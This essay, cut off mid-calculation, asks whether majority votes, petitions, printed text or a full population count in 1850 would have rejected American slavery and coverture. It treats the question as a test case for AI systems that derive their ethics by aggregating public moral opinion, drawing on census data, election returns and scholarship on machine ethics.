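# Would any way of aggregating 1850 opinion have rejected slavery and coverture?

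## What were slavery and coverture in 1850, and what would rejecting them mean?

Slavery and coverture were legal institutions that governed millions of people in the United States in 1850. Slavery made one person the property of another. Coverture, a doctrine that most American states inherited from English common law, put most of a married woman's property, contracts and legal identity under her husband's control. Almost everyone now condemns both. In 1850 slavery had many open defenders, while most people took coverture for granted, so there was little need to defend it.

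That change of mind has made the period a test case for an idea in artificial intelligence. Some researchers have proposed that an AI system should take its ethics from society and not from its programmers. The system would learn a population's moral views, combine them into one verdict using a procedure called an aggregation rule, and act on that verdict. If a system using such a rule in 1850 would have upheld slavery, the same rule might lead a system today to uphold a practice that later generations will find just as bad.

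### The objection from slavery

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues built a system of roughly this kind called Delphi. It is a language model that answers moral questions typed in ordinary English, and they trained it on large collections of human judgments. They showed each example to three paid online workers and took the majority's answer as correct.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) argues that treating morality as something that can be estimated by averaging people's judgments is a category error. It contrasts morality with Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the mean guess fell very near the true figure. Anyone with a scale can check an ox's weight, but there is no such check for morality. The average of a population's moral judgments mostly reflects the majority or the status quo, which doesn't make it right.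 The paper's examples include present-day prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe, and the justification of slavery in the nineteenth-century United States.

The slavery example is strong, but Talat and colleagues list slavery's justification among the views "historically accepted" in the country without specifying by whom. More than three million of the country's inhabitants were enslaved, and it's hard to believe that many of them accepted it. So the example could support either of two complaints. Averaging may be the wrong operation, because even the widest count of opinion would not have condemned slavery. Or averaging may be fine, and a wider count that included the people left out would have condemned it. Talat and colleagues also make the second complaint about Delphi, noting that the workers behind its source data, where their background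 was recorded, were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States. Their main argument is the first, but the fact that slavery was once respectable doesn't settle which is right.

### What the law let a slaveholder do

Slavery was mostly a matter of state law, and the fifteen slave states differed in detail but agreed on the main rules. An owner could sell an enslaved person, mortgage her, hire her out, give her away or leave her to an heir. He took everything her work produced and owed her no wages. Her children belonged to him from birth, whoever their father was, because a child inherited the mother's status. In most slave states he could sell those children away from her at any age.

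An owner could also use force. In *State v. Mann*, a North Carolina case of 1829, John Mann had hired an enslaved woman named Lydia and shot her when she ran from a whipping. A jury convicted him of assault, but the state's supreme court overturned the conviction. Judge Thomas Ruffin wrote that the master's power "must be absolute". Killing an enslaved person could still be murder, and several states had statutes against cruelty. But Southern courts did not let Black witnesses testify against white defendants, so these laws were hard to enforce on a plantation where every witness was enslaved. No slave state punished an owner for raping a woman he enslaved.

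Enslaved people had almost no legal rights. They could not legally own property, make a binding contract or bring a lawsuit, apart from a narrow class of suits claiming freedom. Several states made it a crime to teach them to read. Reaching a free state did not end the owner's claim, and the Fugitive Slave Act of September 1850 strengthened it. Under the Act, federal commissioners decided whether to send an accused runaway south, without a jury and without hearing the accused person's testimony.

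Enslaved couples married, often with a ceremony, but their marriages had no legal force, so coverture did not govern them. An owner could sell either spouse the next day. An enslaved husband gained no right to his wife's wages or property, since she had neither, and the owner already held the powers that coverture gave to husbands, along with much worse ones. Any claim about what coverture did to "women" in 1850 therefore applies only to free women.

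### What a wife lost under coverture

William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69) was the standard text for American lawyers. Blackstone wrote that marriage made husband and wife one person in law and that the wife's legal existence was "suspended" while it lasted, so in practice that one person was the husband.

Money, furniture, livestock and other movable property that a woman brought to the marriage became her husband's outright. Her land stayed in her name, but he managed it and kept the rents; he could not sell it for good without her consent. Any wages she earned were his. She could not make her own contracts, and she could not sue or be sued unless he joined the case. In most places she could not make a valid will of her land. If the couple separated, the father had the first claim to the children, although American judges had begun to weigh the children's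 welfare and sometimes gave young ones to the mother. In return the husband owed her support and was liable for her debts, and if he died first she had the use of a third of his land for life.

The doctrine had exceptions. Single women and widows could own property, trade and sue. Rich families used trusts to keep a daughter's inheritance away from her husband. Louisiana and Texas followed French and Spanish models that gave a wife a nominal share of marital property, which her husband controlled. By 1850 several states had begun to change the property rules by statute.

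Slavery was far more severe than coverture. A woman consented to marry, her husband could not sell her, and coverture ended when he died. The two institutions also overlapped. Where state law classed enslaved people as movable property, those a woman had inherited became her husband's when she married, like her other movable property.

### How many people, and who could vote

The table below shows the population in 1850. The figures for white and Black residents by sex come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Race by Sex, for the United States, Urban and Rural, 1950*, which includes figures back to 1850. The total number of enslaved people comes from NCpedia's *Free, slave, and total population of North Carolina and the United States*. The split of the Black population by sex and legal status is based on the U.S. Census Bureau's *Population, by Age, Sex, Race, and Nativity*, with two cells calculated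 by subtraction.

| Group | Male | Female | Total | Share of population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 10,026,402 | 9,526,666 | 19,553,068 | 84.3% |
| Free Black | 208,724 | 225,771 | 434,495 | 1.9% |
| Enslaved | 1,602,534 | 1,601,779 | 3,204,313 | 13.8% |
| All | 11,837,660 | 11,354,216 | 23,191,876 | 100% |

These numbers include children and leave out most Native Americans, whom the census takers did not count. There is no row for wives because the census takers asked who had married within the past year but not who was married. Nobody knows exactly how many women lived under coverture on census day, but the number was well below the 9.75 million free women and girls.

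About 2.9 million men voted in the presidential election of 1848, roughly one-eighth of the population counted in the 1850 census. No state let women or enslaved people vote. Most states had dropped their property requirements for white men over 21, though some still required a tax payment and a few kept a property test for some voters or some offices. Free Black men voted on the same terms as white men only in the New England states of Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. New York let them vote if they owned $250 worth of property, a test it no longer applied to white men.

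### Four grades of rejection

A yes-or-no answer to whether a population "rejected slavery" in 1850 would group together people who wanted very different things. The same is true of coverture, so it helps to distinguish degrees of rejection.

| Grade | Slavery | Coverture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | It is wrong in principle | A wife should keep her own property |
| 2 | It should not spread to new territory | A wife should keep her own earnings |
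| 3 | It should be abolished where it exists | A wife should be able to contract and sue, and have an equal claim to her children |
| 4 | The people it freed should be legal equals | Husband and wife should be full legal equals |

A person could accept one slavery grade and still be far from accepting the next. Henry Clay, the Kentucky senator, supported grade 3 in a very gradual form but flatly refused grade 4. He called slavery a great evil, and in 1849 he publicly urged Kentucky to abolish it in slow stages and then ship the freed people to Africa. He also held dozens of people in slavery himself. Similarly, the free state of Illinois had an 1848 constitution that banned slavery but required the legislature to keep free Black people from settling there.

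The grades also do not strictly build on each other. A white farmer could want slavery kept out of the West because he did not want to compete with unpaid labor, or to live near Black people at all, without thinking that slavery wronged anybody. He would meet grade 2 but not grade 1. A verdict that stopped at grade 2 would have left all 3,204,313 enslaved people in slavery.

The coverture column instead goes through the doctrine piece by piece. Supporting its first grade doesn't require any view about women's equality. A father might support it to keep the family farm out of reach of a son-in-law's creditors. Someone could back grades 1 and 2 and still think a husband should head the household and speak for it in public.

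Today's judgment matches grade 4 in both columns, where legal equality includes the vote on equal terms. Hardly anyone now would say that a society had dealt rightly with slavery if it freed enslaved people but barred them from courts, schools and polling places. Most people would still consider a wife subordinate if she owned her wages but could not vote. A rule that reached grade 1 or 2 in 1850 would have matched part of today's judgment, and how much credit it deserves depends on which part.

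Using today's judgment as the yardstick brings in a standard from outside 1850, but this is unavoidable. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, makes the general point in discussing the "wisdom of the crowd" as a reason for aggregating moral views. Anyone who claims that crowds give better answers needs a prior idea of "better", and taking that idea from the crowd would be circular.

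### Standing, measurement and aggregation

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) argues more broadly that a society has many aggregate moral views, not just one, and that which one a designer gets depends on three choices.

Standing is the choice of whose views count. For 1850, the options range from only the men who could vote, to all free adults, to every adult in the country. One could also give more weight to the people the decision affects most.

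Measurement is the choice of how to find out those views. Baum stresses that different methods can give opposite readings of the same person. For example, a car that watches an environmentalist drive fast will learn to speed, while one that asks for her opinion will learn to save fuel. The same problem arises, with more at stake, for Clay, who would count as an opponent of slavery if judged by his speeches but as a supporter if judged by his household. Enslaved people's views are hard to measure for a different reason, because the law kept them from voting and kept most of them from writing. Baum discusses measurement by proxy, in which someone else answers for those who cannot answer for themselves. In 1850 the law had already appointed the owner to speak for the enslaved and, under coverture, the husband to speak for his wife.

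Baum also classifies idealized preferences, the views people would hold if they were better informed or had thought longer, as a measurement issue. Some proposals for AI would use these in place of what people actually believe. Baum doubts that more reflection reliably improves moral views, because philosophers who reason carefully sometimes reach conclusions that nearly everyone else finds appalling.

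Aggregation, in his narrower sense, is the choice of how to combine people's views after collecting them. One way is a simple majority. Another is to weight views by intensity, so that a strong preference among a tenth of the population can outweigh a mild one among six-tenths. That requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which is difficult when both sides regard their position as beyond bargaining, as committed abolitionists and planters did. The result can also depend on how people are grouped. Every state has two senators whatever its population, so a count by states can differ from a count by people.

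An invented example shows how much the result can depend solely on who has standing. A county has 100 adults, of whom 30 are free men, 30 are free women, 20 are enslaved men and 20 are enslaved women. They are asked whether to abolish slavery in the county, and a simple majority decides. One in five free men and one in five free women say yes, as do all of the enslaved adults.

If only the free men have standing, abolition loses by 24 votes to 6. If the free women are added, it still loses, by 48 to 12. If all 100 adults in the county have standing, it wins by 52 to 48. Each person's opinion, the question and the majority rule are the same in all three cases.

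Letting the invented county vote on who gets a vote doesn't solve the problem. Baum explains that somebody must first decide who takes part in that earlier vote, and that this decision will usually determine the result. He points out that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. In the invented county, the free men could well vote to keep the franchise to themselves. For the same reason, a designer can't leave the choice of standing to the AI, which would need some starting set of people to consult. Whether anyone in 1850 could have justified giving more people standing is a separate question from what doing so would have produced.

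The example's result depends on enslaved people making up two-fifths of the invented county. They made up about one-seventh of the country, so even if all of them had voted for abolition, the national verdict would have depended on what free people thought.

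## Would a majority of voters have rejected slavery?

Scientific polling of national opinion began only in the 1930s, so we have to infer the majority's view of slavery in 1850 from other evidence, most obviously votes. Nearly all voters were white men, so votes don't show what everyone else thought. Even white men's votes are hard to interpret, because Americans rarely voted on slavery by itself. They mostly voted for candidates who had positions on slavery, banks, tariffs and land.

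### What a Free Soil vote meant

The nearest thing to an antislavery vote in the national elections around 1850 was a vote for the Free Soil Party. Its candidate in 1848, the former president Martin Van Buren, won 291,501 votes, or 10.1 percent. In 1852, its candidate John P. Hale of New Hampshire won about 155,000, or 4.9 percent.

A Free Soil vote was a vote for grade 2 and nothing higher, so neither figure shows the share of voters who wanted abolition. In its 1848 platform, the party demanded that Congress keep slavery out of the territories and admit no more slave states, but it promised that Congress would leave slavery alone in the states where it already existed. The party also wanted free land for settlers and cheaper postage. David Wilmot, the Pennsylvania congressman who had first proposed banning slavery from land taken from Mexico, told the House in 1847 that he was defending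 white labor and had no "morbid sympathy for the slave". He backed Van Buren the next year.

Some Free Soil votes had even less to do with slavery. About 120,000 of Van Buren's votes came from New York, his home state, where many Democrats were angry at how their national party had treated him and his friends. Most of them had gone back to the Democrats by 1852, when Hale got only about 25,000 votes there. New York accounts for roughly 70 percent of the Free Soil Party's national loss, so the quarrel there explains most of the drop. The party's language about slavery had also become much stronger, and its 1852 platform called slavery a sin against God and a crime against man, but the drop doesn't show that voters disliked this moral version and preferred the mild one.

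In 1848, voters who wanted the federal government to abolish slavery everywhere could support Gerrit Smith, a wealthy New York reformer who argued that the Constitution already gave it the power to do so. Running for what remained of the older Liberty Party, he won about 2,500 votes nationwide, less than a tenth of one percent. That total understates abolitionist feeling. Parties printed their own ballots, so a voter without a Smith ticket had little chance of voting for him. Many abolitionists preferred a candidate with some prospects, and others refused on principle to vote at all. But even fifty times Smith's total would have been far short of a majority.

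Opposition to slavery's spread was much wider than the Free Soil vote. Turner recounts in *Kentucky State Politics in the Early 1850's* that Wilmot's ban passed the House of Representatives more than once but failed in the Senate. It passed the House even though seats there were based on a population count that included three-fifths of enslaved people, which gave the slave states more seats than their free population would have earned. Only the Senate's equal representation of states stopped it. Many Northern Whigs and Democrats evidently agreed with the Free Soilers about the territories but stayed in their own parties.

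A ban on slavery in the territories would have needed about 71 percent of free-state voters to win a national referendum, a high but not implausible share. This assumes that nearly all voters in the slave states, which cast about 30 percent of the votes in 1848, would have opposed the ban.

### Lincoln's vote in 1860

The 1860 election gives some idea of whether the free states could have cleared it. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency that year as the candidate of the Republican Party, which had taken over the Free Soil position on the territories. He got 39.8 percent of the national vote and about 54 percent in the free states. In most of the slave states, nobody handed out ballots for him. In Kentucky, where he was born, he was on the ballot and got 1,364 votes, or 0.9 percent, according to figures published by the Kentucky Legislature.

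After ten more years of argument, and with the country about to break apart, the party that wanted to stop slavery from spreading was still well short of 71 percent in the free states. But Lincoln's share is a lower bound on opposition to slavery's spread. His main Northern rival, Stephen Douglas, wanted settlers in each territory to decide whether to allow slavery, and some Douglas voters surely hoped the settlers would reject it. A national majority for grade 2 in 1850 is therefore possible, but the election returns aren't enough to establish it.

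They are much clearer about the higher grades. The Republicans promised in their 1860 platform to respect the right of each state to control its own "domestic institutions", which everyone understood to include slavery. Lincoln often said that slavery was wrong, but in 1858 he told an Illinois crowd that he had never favored letting Black people vote or serve on juries. So even the winning candidate of 1860 asked for grades 1 and 2, left grade 3 to the slave states, and disclaimed grade 4.

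### Kentucky, 1849

One of those states, Kentucky, came close to putting grade 3 before its voters. It was a promising place to try. It had 192,470 enslaved people in 1849, mostly in eleven counties, and slaveholders were a minority of its voters. White Kentuckians had argued about slavery in public for twenty years. They could also see a free state across the Ohio River growing faster than theirs, and many blamed slavery for the difference.

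In 1847 and 1848 Kentucky's voters approved a convention to write a new constitution. Opponents of slavery hoped it would begin emancipation, while many slaveholders hoped it would make emancipation harder. In February 1849 the legislature declared its opposition to emancipation in any form and undid an 1833 law against bringing enslaved people into the state. The same month Henry Clay published his plan for gradual emancipation. It would have freed only people born after 1855 or 1860, and only when they turned 25, so nobody would have left slavery under the plan before 1880. Everyone already enslaved when it began would have stayed enslaved for life. The state would have hired out the people it freed for up to three years to pay for shipping them to Africa.

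The emancipationists, as supporters of such plans called themselves, asked for even less. Strassmaier (1963), in *Kentucky Antislavery Thought, 1830-1850*, describes how they argued over what to demand when they met at Frankfort in April 1849. Some wanted to campaign directly on emancipation. Others pointed out that about three-quarters of the counties had sent nobody to the meeting, and warned that a bold demand would lead to defeat. The cautious side mostly won. In their final platform, the emancipationists condemned slavery as contrary to natural rights, but asked only that the new constitution ban further imports of enslaved people and leave Kentuckians free to adopt gradual emancipation later. Any such plan would apply only to people not yet born and would have to remove them from the state.

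The emancipationists lost badly anyway. Kentuckians elected 100 delegates that August, and Turner counts three antislavery men among them. Strassmaier says no emancipation candidate won a seat, although together they polled thousands of votes. They may be counting different things, since a delegate could dislike slavery without having run on the emancipation ticket. Howard (1979), in *Robert J. Breckinridge and the Slavery Controversy in Kentucky in 1849*, calls the result a total defeat.

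The seats exaggerate how one-sided opinion was. A candidate who takes 30 percent in every county wins nothing, and where no emancipationist stood, nobody could vote for one. Other things also weighed on the result:

- Kentuckians voted out loud. A tenant or debtor who wanted emancipation had to announce it in front of his landlord or creditor.
- Many Whigs voted for proslavery Democrats to keep the emancipationists out, and politicians of both parties who had sympathized with the cause kept away from it.
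- Cholera spread through the state in July. In Lexington it was killing eight to twelve people a day, and organizers cancelled meetings.
- In Madison County the antislavery politician Cassius Clay killed a man in a brawl at a campaign debate. The emancipation candidate there got 688 votes and lost by more than five to one.

All of this made the defeat look worse than it would have in a clean referendum, but emancipation would probably have lost that too. Robert Breckinridge, a Presbyterian minister who led the emancipation campaign and lost his own race, wrote afterwards that slaveholders were too few to have beaten him. He blamed the votes of white men who owned no slaves, which he put down to prejudice against Black people as workers and as a race. He was explaining his own loss, but it's hard to see how slaveholders could have won without those votes.

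Breckinridge had tried to win those voters by appealing to the same prejudice. Howard quotes him telling the public that emancipation mattered less than making Kentucky a state for the white race. He also spoke forcefully about the wrong done to enslaved families, and he seems to have meant both. Boone County Public Library's *Friends of Emancipation (Boone County, Ky.)* notes that some of the men chosen to represent the cause in that county were slaveholders themselves. Even if Kentucky had voted for emancipation in 1849, the vote would have reflected views very different from today's.

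### A majority that put slavery beyond majorities

The convention wrote a constitution that protected slavery more thoroughly than the old one. Its text, published by the Kentucky Secretary of State, barred the legislature from freeing anyone without the owner's consent unless the state first paid the full price in money and arranged to remove the freed person from Kentucky. The payment option had little practical value because the state's school fund held about $1.3 million, while buying the freedom of everyone enslaved in Kentucky would have cost tens of millions. People freed voluntarily by their owners also had to leave, and staying became a felony. Texas had adopted almost the same restriction on its legislature in 1845, according to Tarlton Law Library's *Article VIII*.

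The delegates went further in the bill of rights, declaring that an owner's right to a slave was the same as the right to any other property, and that the right of property was "before and higher than any constitutional sanction". They added that absolute power over the property of free men existed nowhere in a republic, "not even in the largest majority".

In May 1850 the voters ratified this constitution by 71,653 to 20,302, so 78 percent of those voting approved a document that denied majorities the power to abolish slavery. The delegates had also made it hard for a later majority to reconsider. Calling another convention required the support of a majority of everyone entitled to vote, at two consecutive elections, so staying home had the same effect as voting no.

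The 78 percent who voted for Kentucky's constitution did not necessarily all support slavery, because the same document let voters elect their judges, limited the state's debt and protected the school fund. A voter who hated slavery but wanted elected judges could not vote on the two separately. Much of the opposition came from Whigs who disliked electing judges. Even Breckinridge, who also wrote against ratification, concentrated on the courts, the schools and how hard the constitution would be to amend.

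Congress ran into the same difficulty that summer. Henry Clay put most of his proposed settlement of the dispute over slavery into a single bill, which included territorial governments for Utah and New Mexico with no mention of slavery. The bill collapsed on July 31. Douglas then split it up and got the pieces through one at a time over the next several weeks, along with a stricter fugitive slave law. Each piece won a majority, made up of different people each time, but the whole package never had one. Hardly anyone's opinion had changed in those weeks. A system that combined views by majority would also have to choose whether to ask about a package or its parts, and could get opposite answers from the same people.

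Strassmaier argues that white Kentuckians of nearly every political view called slavery an evil. Richard Collins, a contemporary newspaper editor, claimed that not a single citizen would want to establish slavery in the state if it weren't already there. The evidence comes from people who wrote or gave speeches, so the argument may not hold for everyone else. By "evil" they also often meant that slavery was bad for white people, because it kept out free labor and held back industry. Still, it's quite possible that a Kentucky majority would have said yes to "Is slavery an evil?" in the same year that it rejected gradual emancipation. If so, an AI designer who asked only that question in a survey would have overestimated Kentucky's opposition to slavery.

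### Oregon, 1857

Voters in Oregon answered a more direct question. On November 7, 1857, as their territory prepared to become a state, they voted separately on the proposed constitution, on whether to allow slavery, and on whether to keep free Black people out. They rejected slavery by 7,727 to 2,645 and voted to exclude free Black people by 8,640 to 1,081.

Taken alone, the slavery vote was a decisive rejection, with three in four voters saying no. But most of them also voted to exclude Black people. At most 1,081 people, about one in ten of those who took part, can have voted against both slavery and exclusion. Everyone else voted for at least one of the two or left one of the questions blank.

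The Oregon Encyclopedia attributes the combination to the settlers, many of whom were farmers from Missouri and other border states who had owned no slaves and had struggled to compete with neighbors who did. They wanted to get away from both slavery and Black people. In 1844, Oregon's early lawmakers had passed a law that banned slavery and threatened to whip free Black people who refused to leave. Voters rescinded it before anyone was whipped. The 1857 clause barred Black people from living in the state, owning property or making contracts there. Officials never enforced it, but it discouraged Black people from coming. The 1860 census found 128 Black residents in a population of 52,465. Oregon's voters didn't repeal the clause until 1926.

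Oregon's voters also had little to lose by banning slavery, since there were very few enslaved people to free and no large class of owners to compensate. California's voters had likewise approved a constitution that banned slavery in 1849, by an overwhelming margin. In Kentucky, where emancipation would have taken away a great deal of wealth and left a large free Black population, voters refused even to allow for the possibility of emancipation later. Majorities rejected slavery fairly easily in places that had very little of it. I doubt that Oregonians were so much more enlightened than Kentuckians that this would explain the different results.

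### Votes on Black suffrage

Free states held several votes on grade 4, legal equality, usually on proposals to let Black men vote on the same terms as white men. In New York, a proposal to drop the property requirement for Black voters got about 28 percent of the vote in 1846 and about 37 percent in 1860.

The second of these votes took place on the same day that Lincoln carried New York with about 54 percent. He received some 363,000 votes, and equal suffrage got fewer than 200,000. Even if everyone who supported equal suffrage voted for Lincoln, about 45 percent of his voters did not support it, though some of them may just have skipped the question. Either way, a majority in New York supported stopping the spread of slavery, but equal suffrage did not win a majority.

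The result of a vote can depend on how officials treat people who skip the question, as it did in Wisconsin. In 1849 its voters approved equal suffrage for Black men by 5,265 to 4,075. But more than 30,000 men voted in the election held that day, so most had left this question blank. State officials decided that the measure needed a majority of everyone who had voted in the election, and declared that it had failed. In 1866 the state's supreme court ruled that a majority of those who answered the question had been enough, and that Black men in Wisconsin had therefore had the right to vote since 1849.

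The table below orders these results by what supporters were asking for. It shows a pattern, but the votes come from different places and years, so they can't be read as a single national poll.

| What supporters wanted | Vote | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No slavery in a new state (grade 2) | Oregon, 1857 | 74% |
| No slavery in the territories (grade 2) | Free Soil, national, 1848 | 10% |
| No slavery in the territories (grade 2) | Lincoln, national, 1860 | 40% |
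| Power to abolish slavery gradually later (short of grade 3) | Kentucky, 1849 | 3 of 100 delegates at most |
| Equal suffrage for Black men (part of grade 4) | New York, 1846 | 28% |
| Equal suffrage for Black men (part of grade 4) | New York, 1860 | 37% |
| Free Black people may live in the state (part of grade 4) | Oregon, 1857 | 11% |

A designer using majority vote in 1850 might have obtained a ban on slavery in new territory, but I see no way to obtain abolition. New York and Oregon were free soil and still refused equality, and there is no reason to think that voters in the slave states would have been more willing to grant it. The theorem that majorities tend to be right assumes that each voter is more likely than not to be right, and on abolition and equality most voters in 1850 were wrong. The theorem also doesn't help in choosing which question to put to them.

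### Petitions and antislavery societies

Antislavery petitions are the best place for a designer to look for opposition to slavery that elections might have missed. Anyone who could sign their name could sign one, and women, who couldn't vote, collected and signed a very large share of them. The American Anti-Slavery Society, the main national abolitionist organization, reported sending Congress petitions with more than 400,000 signatures in the 1837–38 session. The House had already adopted a rule to set such petitions aside without discussion, and it kept some version of that rule until 1844.

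The total counts a person once for each petition they signed, so it doesn't show how many of the country's roughly 16 million people signed. The largest group of signatures, more than 180,000, opposed annexing Texas, where slavery was legal. About 130,000 asked Congress to abolish slavery in the District of Columbia. Very few petitioners asked Congress to abolish slavery in the states, because most people, including most abolitionists, thought it had no power to do so. We therefore can't tell from the petitions how many signers wanted abolition everywhere.

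Petitions also record only supporters, whereas elections count votes on both sides. Some people who didn't sign opposed the petition, some never saw it, and others agreed but worried about what the neighbors would think. In most of the South, carrying an antislavery petition from door to door would have been dangerous.

Membership in an antislavery society is a better sign of what someone believed. The American Anti-Slavery Society's founders committed it in 1833 to immediate abolition and equal civil rights for Black people, so a member who took those principles seriously was at grade 3 and much of the way to grade 4. By the late 1830s its leaders put the membership of the local societies, including women and free Black members, at a little over 100,000. That would have been well under one percent of the population. Joining a society and paying dues takes much more commitment than agreeing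 with it, so there were more abolitionists than members, though nobody knows how many more.

These figures are more useful for measuring how strongly people felt. A few hundred thousand people cared enough about slavery to sign and circulate petitions year after year, knowing that the House would ignore them. A simple majority vote would have given each of them the same weight as a man who had never thought about the issue.

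### Why counting words is different from counting people

An AI system that learned morality from the past would probably learn from text rather than ballots or petitions, and there is a great deal of text from around 1850. That year's census counted about 2,500 newspapers and magazines, and most white adults could read. So one might try to collect everything Americans printed about slavery and see which side it favored.

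Such a count would measure how much each person published. Ministers, lawyers, editors and politicians wrote most of what appeared, and most of the large publishers were in a few Northern cities. Many newspapers depended on a political party for money and printed what the party wanted. Over ten years, a weekly columnist would contribute hundreds of times as many words as someone who wrote one letter to the editor, and a farmer who wrote nothing would contribute none.

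In a hypothetical town of 1,000 voters, fifty oppose slavery and publish a weekly paper about it. Another fifty defend slavery and write an occasional letter. The other 900 would vote to leave slavery alone but publish nothing about it. A count of the town's printed words might come out ten to one against slavery, even though a vote would go nineteen to one the other way.

Harriet Beecher Stowe published her antislavery novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* in March 1852, and it sold about 300,000 copies in the United States within a year. In that November's presidential election, John P. Hale, the Free Soil candidate, got about 155,000 votes. Many of Stowe's readers were women or children and couldn't vote, and many of the men who cried over the book presumably voted for Franklin Pierce, who had promised to enforce the Fugitive Slave Act. The book's sales are good evidence that people were interested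 in slavery, but not of what they wanted the government to do about it.

### How the South kept antislavery writing out of print

Censorship made the record even less representative. In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society began mailing large numbers of pamphlets to the South. A mob in Charleston, South Carolina, took a batch from the post office and burned it. The postmaster general, Amos Kendall, had no legal power to ban the pamphlets, but he let Southern postmasters hold them back. Southern states also passed laws against writing that might encourage enslaved people to rebel, and officials could interpret those laws to cover almost any criticism of slavery. Louisiana's 1830 law allowed the death penalty.

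Moderate critics of slavery had trouble too. Robert Breckinridge, then living in Baltimore, published a religious magazine in which he supported gradual emancipation and attacked the abolitionists. Howard relates that in 1838 people in Petersburg, Virginia, seized a copy at the post office and burned it as incendiary. People who found even that magazine too radical would probably have accepted little or no criticism of slavery.

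Kentucky was more tolerant than most slave states, but residents still stopped two editors from printing antislavery newspapers there. James Birney, a former slaveholder turned abolitionist, tried to start one in the 1830s. Local opposition forced him to publish it from Ohio, where a Cincinnati mob wrecked his press in 1836. Cassius Clay started an antislavery paper in Lexington in 1845. That August, after he printed an article that seemed to threaten slaveholders with violence, a committee of citizens packed up his press and sent it to Cincinnati. Kentucky's 1850 constitution nevertheless promised that every citizen could "freely speak, write, and print on any subject".

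The campaign in Kentucky shows that thousands of white Southerners, in at least one state, had doubts about slavery and said so when they had the chance. Southern newspapers gave little sign of such doubts, but their editors knew what would happen if they printed them, so nobody can work out from the papers how many more doubters there were in Virginia or Georgia. Some Southern whites who kept quiet would certainly have defended slavery if asked, but the written record doesn't distinguish them from those who were afraid to criticize it.

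### Language models trained on old text

Several groups have recently trained language models only on text from before a certain date. One aim is to build a model without information about later events that can answer questions roughly in the manner of the period. If a model were trained only on text written before 1850, one could ask it about slavery a thousand times and count the answers.

Hayk Grigorian's TimeCapsuleLLM is the closest in date. He trained it from scratch on texts published in London between 1800 and 1875. But the texts are British, and Parliament had voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire. They also run ten years past American abolition. Another model, talkie-1930, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026, is much larger and was trained on English text published before 1931. Most of its training text on American slavery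 would therefore come from people who knew that slavery had ended, and quite a lot of it from people born after the Civil War. Its answers about opinion in 1850 would be largely secondhand.

Keeping later knowledge out of a historical model is also difficult. An old book may have a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded the wrong date for it. The builders of talkie-1930 reported that their model knew some things about events after 1930 despite their filtering. They also used a present-day AI model to grade its answers while teaching it to hold a conversation, and acknowledged that this could make it behave in modern ways. That would matter a great deal for moral questions, because modern chatbots are trained to condemn slavery, and one used as a grader could teach a historical model to condemn it too.

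Keeping all later text out of a historical language model's training data wouldn't make its answers representative of the public. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues at the University of Zurich, who have trained a series of historical models with cut-off dates starting in 1913, warn that the models don't mirror public opinion, because published text overrepresents educated people and dominant views. Scholars then filter the text again by choosing which publications to preserve and scan. Running the model a thousand times doesn't correct this, because every answer draws on the same books and newspapers. The model's output can show which arguments about slavery were common in print and how they fitted together, but not how many people believed them.

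## Would counting the whole population have rejected slavery?

Every ten years the United States counted nearly everyone in the country, including enslaved people, and Congress used the totals to divide the seats in the House of Representatives among the states. By 1850, counting enslaved people already gave slave states extra seats. This helped slaveholders, because free voters chose who filled those seats. Giving each enslaved person a vote would have weakened slaveholders.

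### How the three-fifths clause worked

The Constitution based each state's share of seats on its free population plus "three fifths of all other Persons", meaning enslaved people. Teaching American History's *The Three Fifths Clause* points out that free Black people counted in full.

A state with 100,000 free people and 100,000 slaves had a count of 160,000, so it got about 60 percent more seats than a state with 100,000 free people and no slaves. Counting enslaved people therefore shifted seats to the fifteen states where almost all of them lived. White women and children couldn't vote either, but they made up a fairly similar share of the free population everywhere, so counting them moved few seats between states.

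New Hampshire had about 318,000 people in 1850, all of them free, and got three House seats after that year's census. South Carolina had about 284,000 free people and got six, according to the seat totals Fisher compiled in 1854 in *The Progress of the United States of America*. The difference came from South Carolina's 384,984 slaves.

The table shows how many seats the slave states would have had under three ways of counting. The middle row is the actual result. The other two are estimates based on dividing the seats in proportion to the population totals in Weber State University's *Statistics on Slavery*, so they could be off by a seat or two.

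| How enslaved people counted | Slave-state seats, out of 234 | Share of the House |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | about 75 | 32% |
| As three-fifths | 90 | 38% |
| In full | about 97 | 41% |

The clause therefore gave the slave states about 15 more seats than they would have had if only free people counted, and about seven fewer than if everyone had counted in full. Marquette University's *What Difference Did the Constitution’s Three-Fifths Clause Really Make?* (2013) puts the second figure at two or three, which looks too low. It assumes the South had 39 percent of the 1850 population, but the census totals give 41.5 percent, a difference of about Missouri's population. The paper is still right in its main point that the slave states would have been a minority in the House even if enslaved people had counted in full.

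Slaveholders wanted the fraction to be higher, though many people now read it as an insult to enslaved people, who deserved to count as whole persons. *IPUMS Full Count Datasets of Slaves and Slaveholders in the United States* (Hacker, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) notes that most Southern delegates to the 1787 convention wanted slaves to count in full but not vote, while antislavery Northern delegates didn't want them to count at all. Southern politicians were still unhappy about the compromise more than seventy years later. *A Compact for the Good of America?* (Rael) quotes John Landrum, a Louisiana congressman, complaining during the secession crisis that a count of the total population would have given the South sixteen more members.

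In an 1820 diary entry, John Quincy Adams, the future president, called slaves "persons not to be represented themselves" and complained that their masters got nearly a double share of representation on their account. *The Three-Fifths Rule and the Presidential Elections of 1800 and 1824* (Rosin, 2018) reproduces the entry.

A survey designer could repeat the mistake today with an ordinary technique. Suppose he had asked only free people about slavery in 1850, state by state, and then weighted each state's answer by its total population to include everybody. The slave states had about 32 percent of the country's free people, but the weighting would have raised their share of the result to about 41 percent, because counting the enslaved people would have added to their owners' influence.

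### One vote for each person

A population count differs in that each person counts toward their own view. To see what rejecting slavery would have required, we can first assume that every Black American, free or enslaved, opposed it. The 1850 census counted 3,638,808 Black people and 19,553,068 white people.

- Half of the total population of 23,191,876 is 11,595,938.
- Subtracting the Black votes leaves 7,957,130 votes to find among whites.
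- That is 40.7 percent of the white population.

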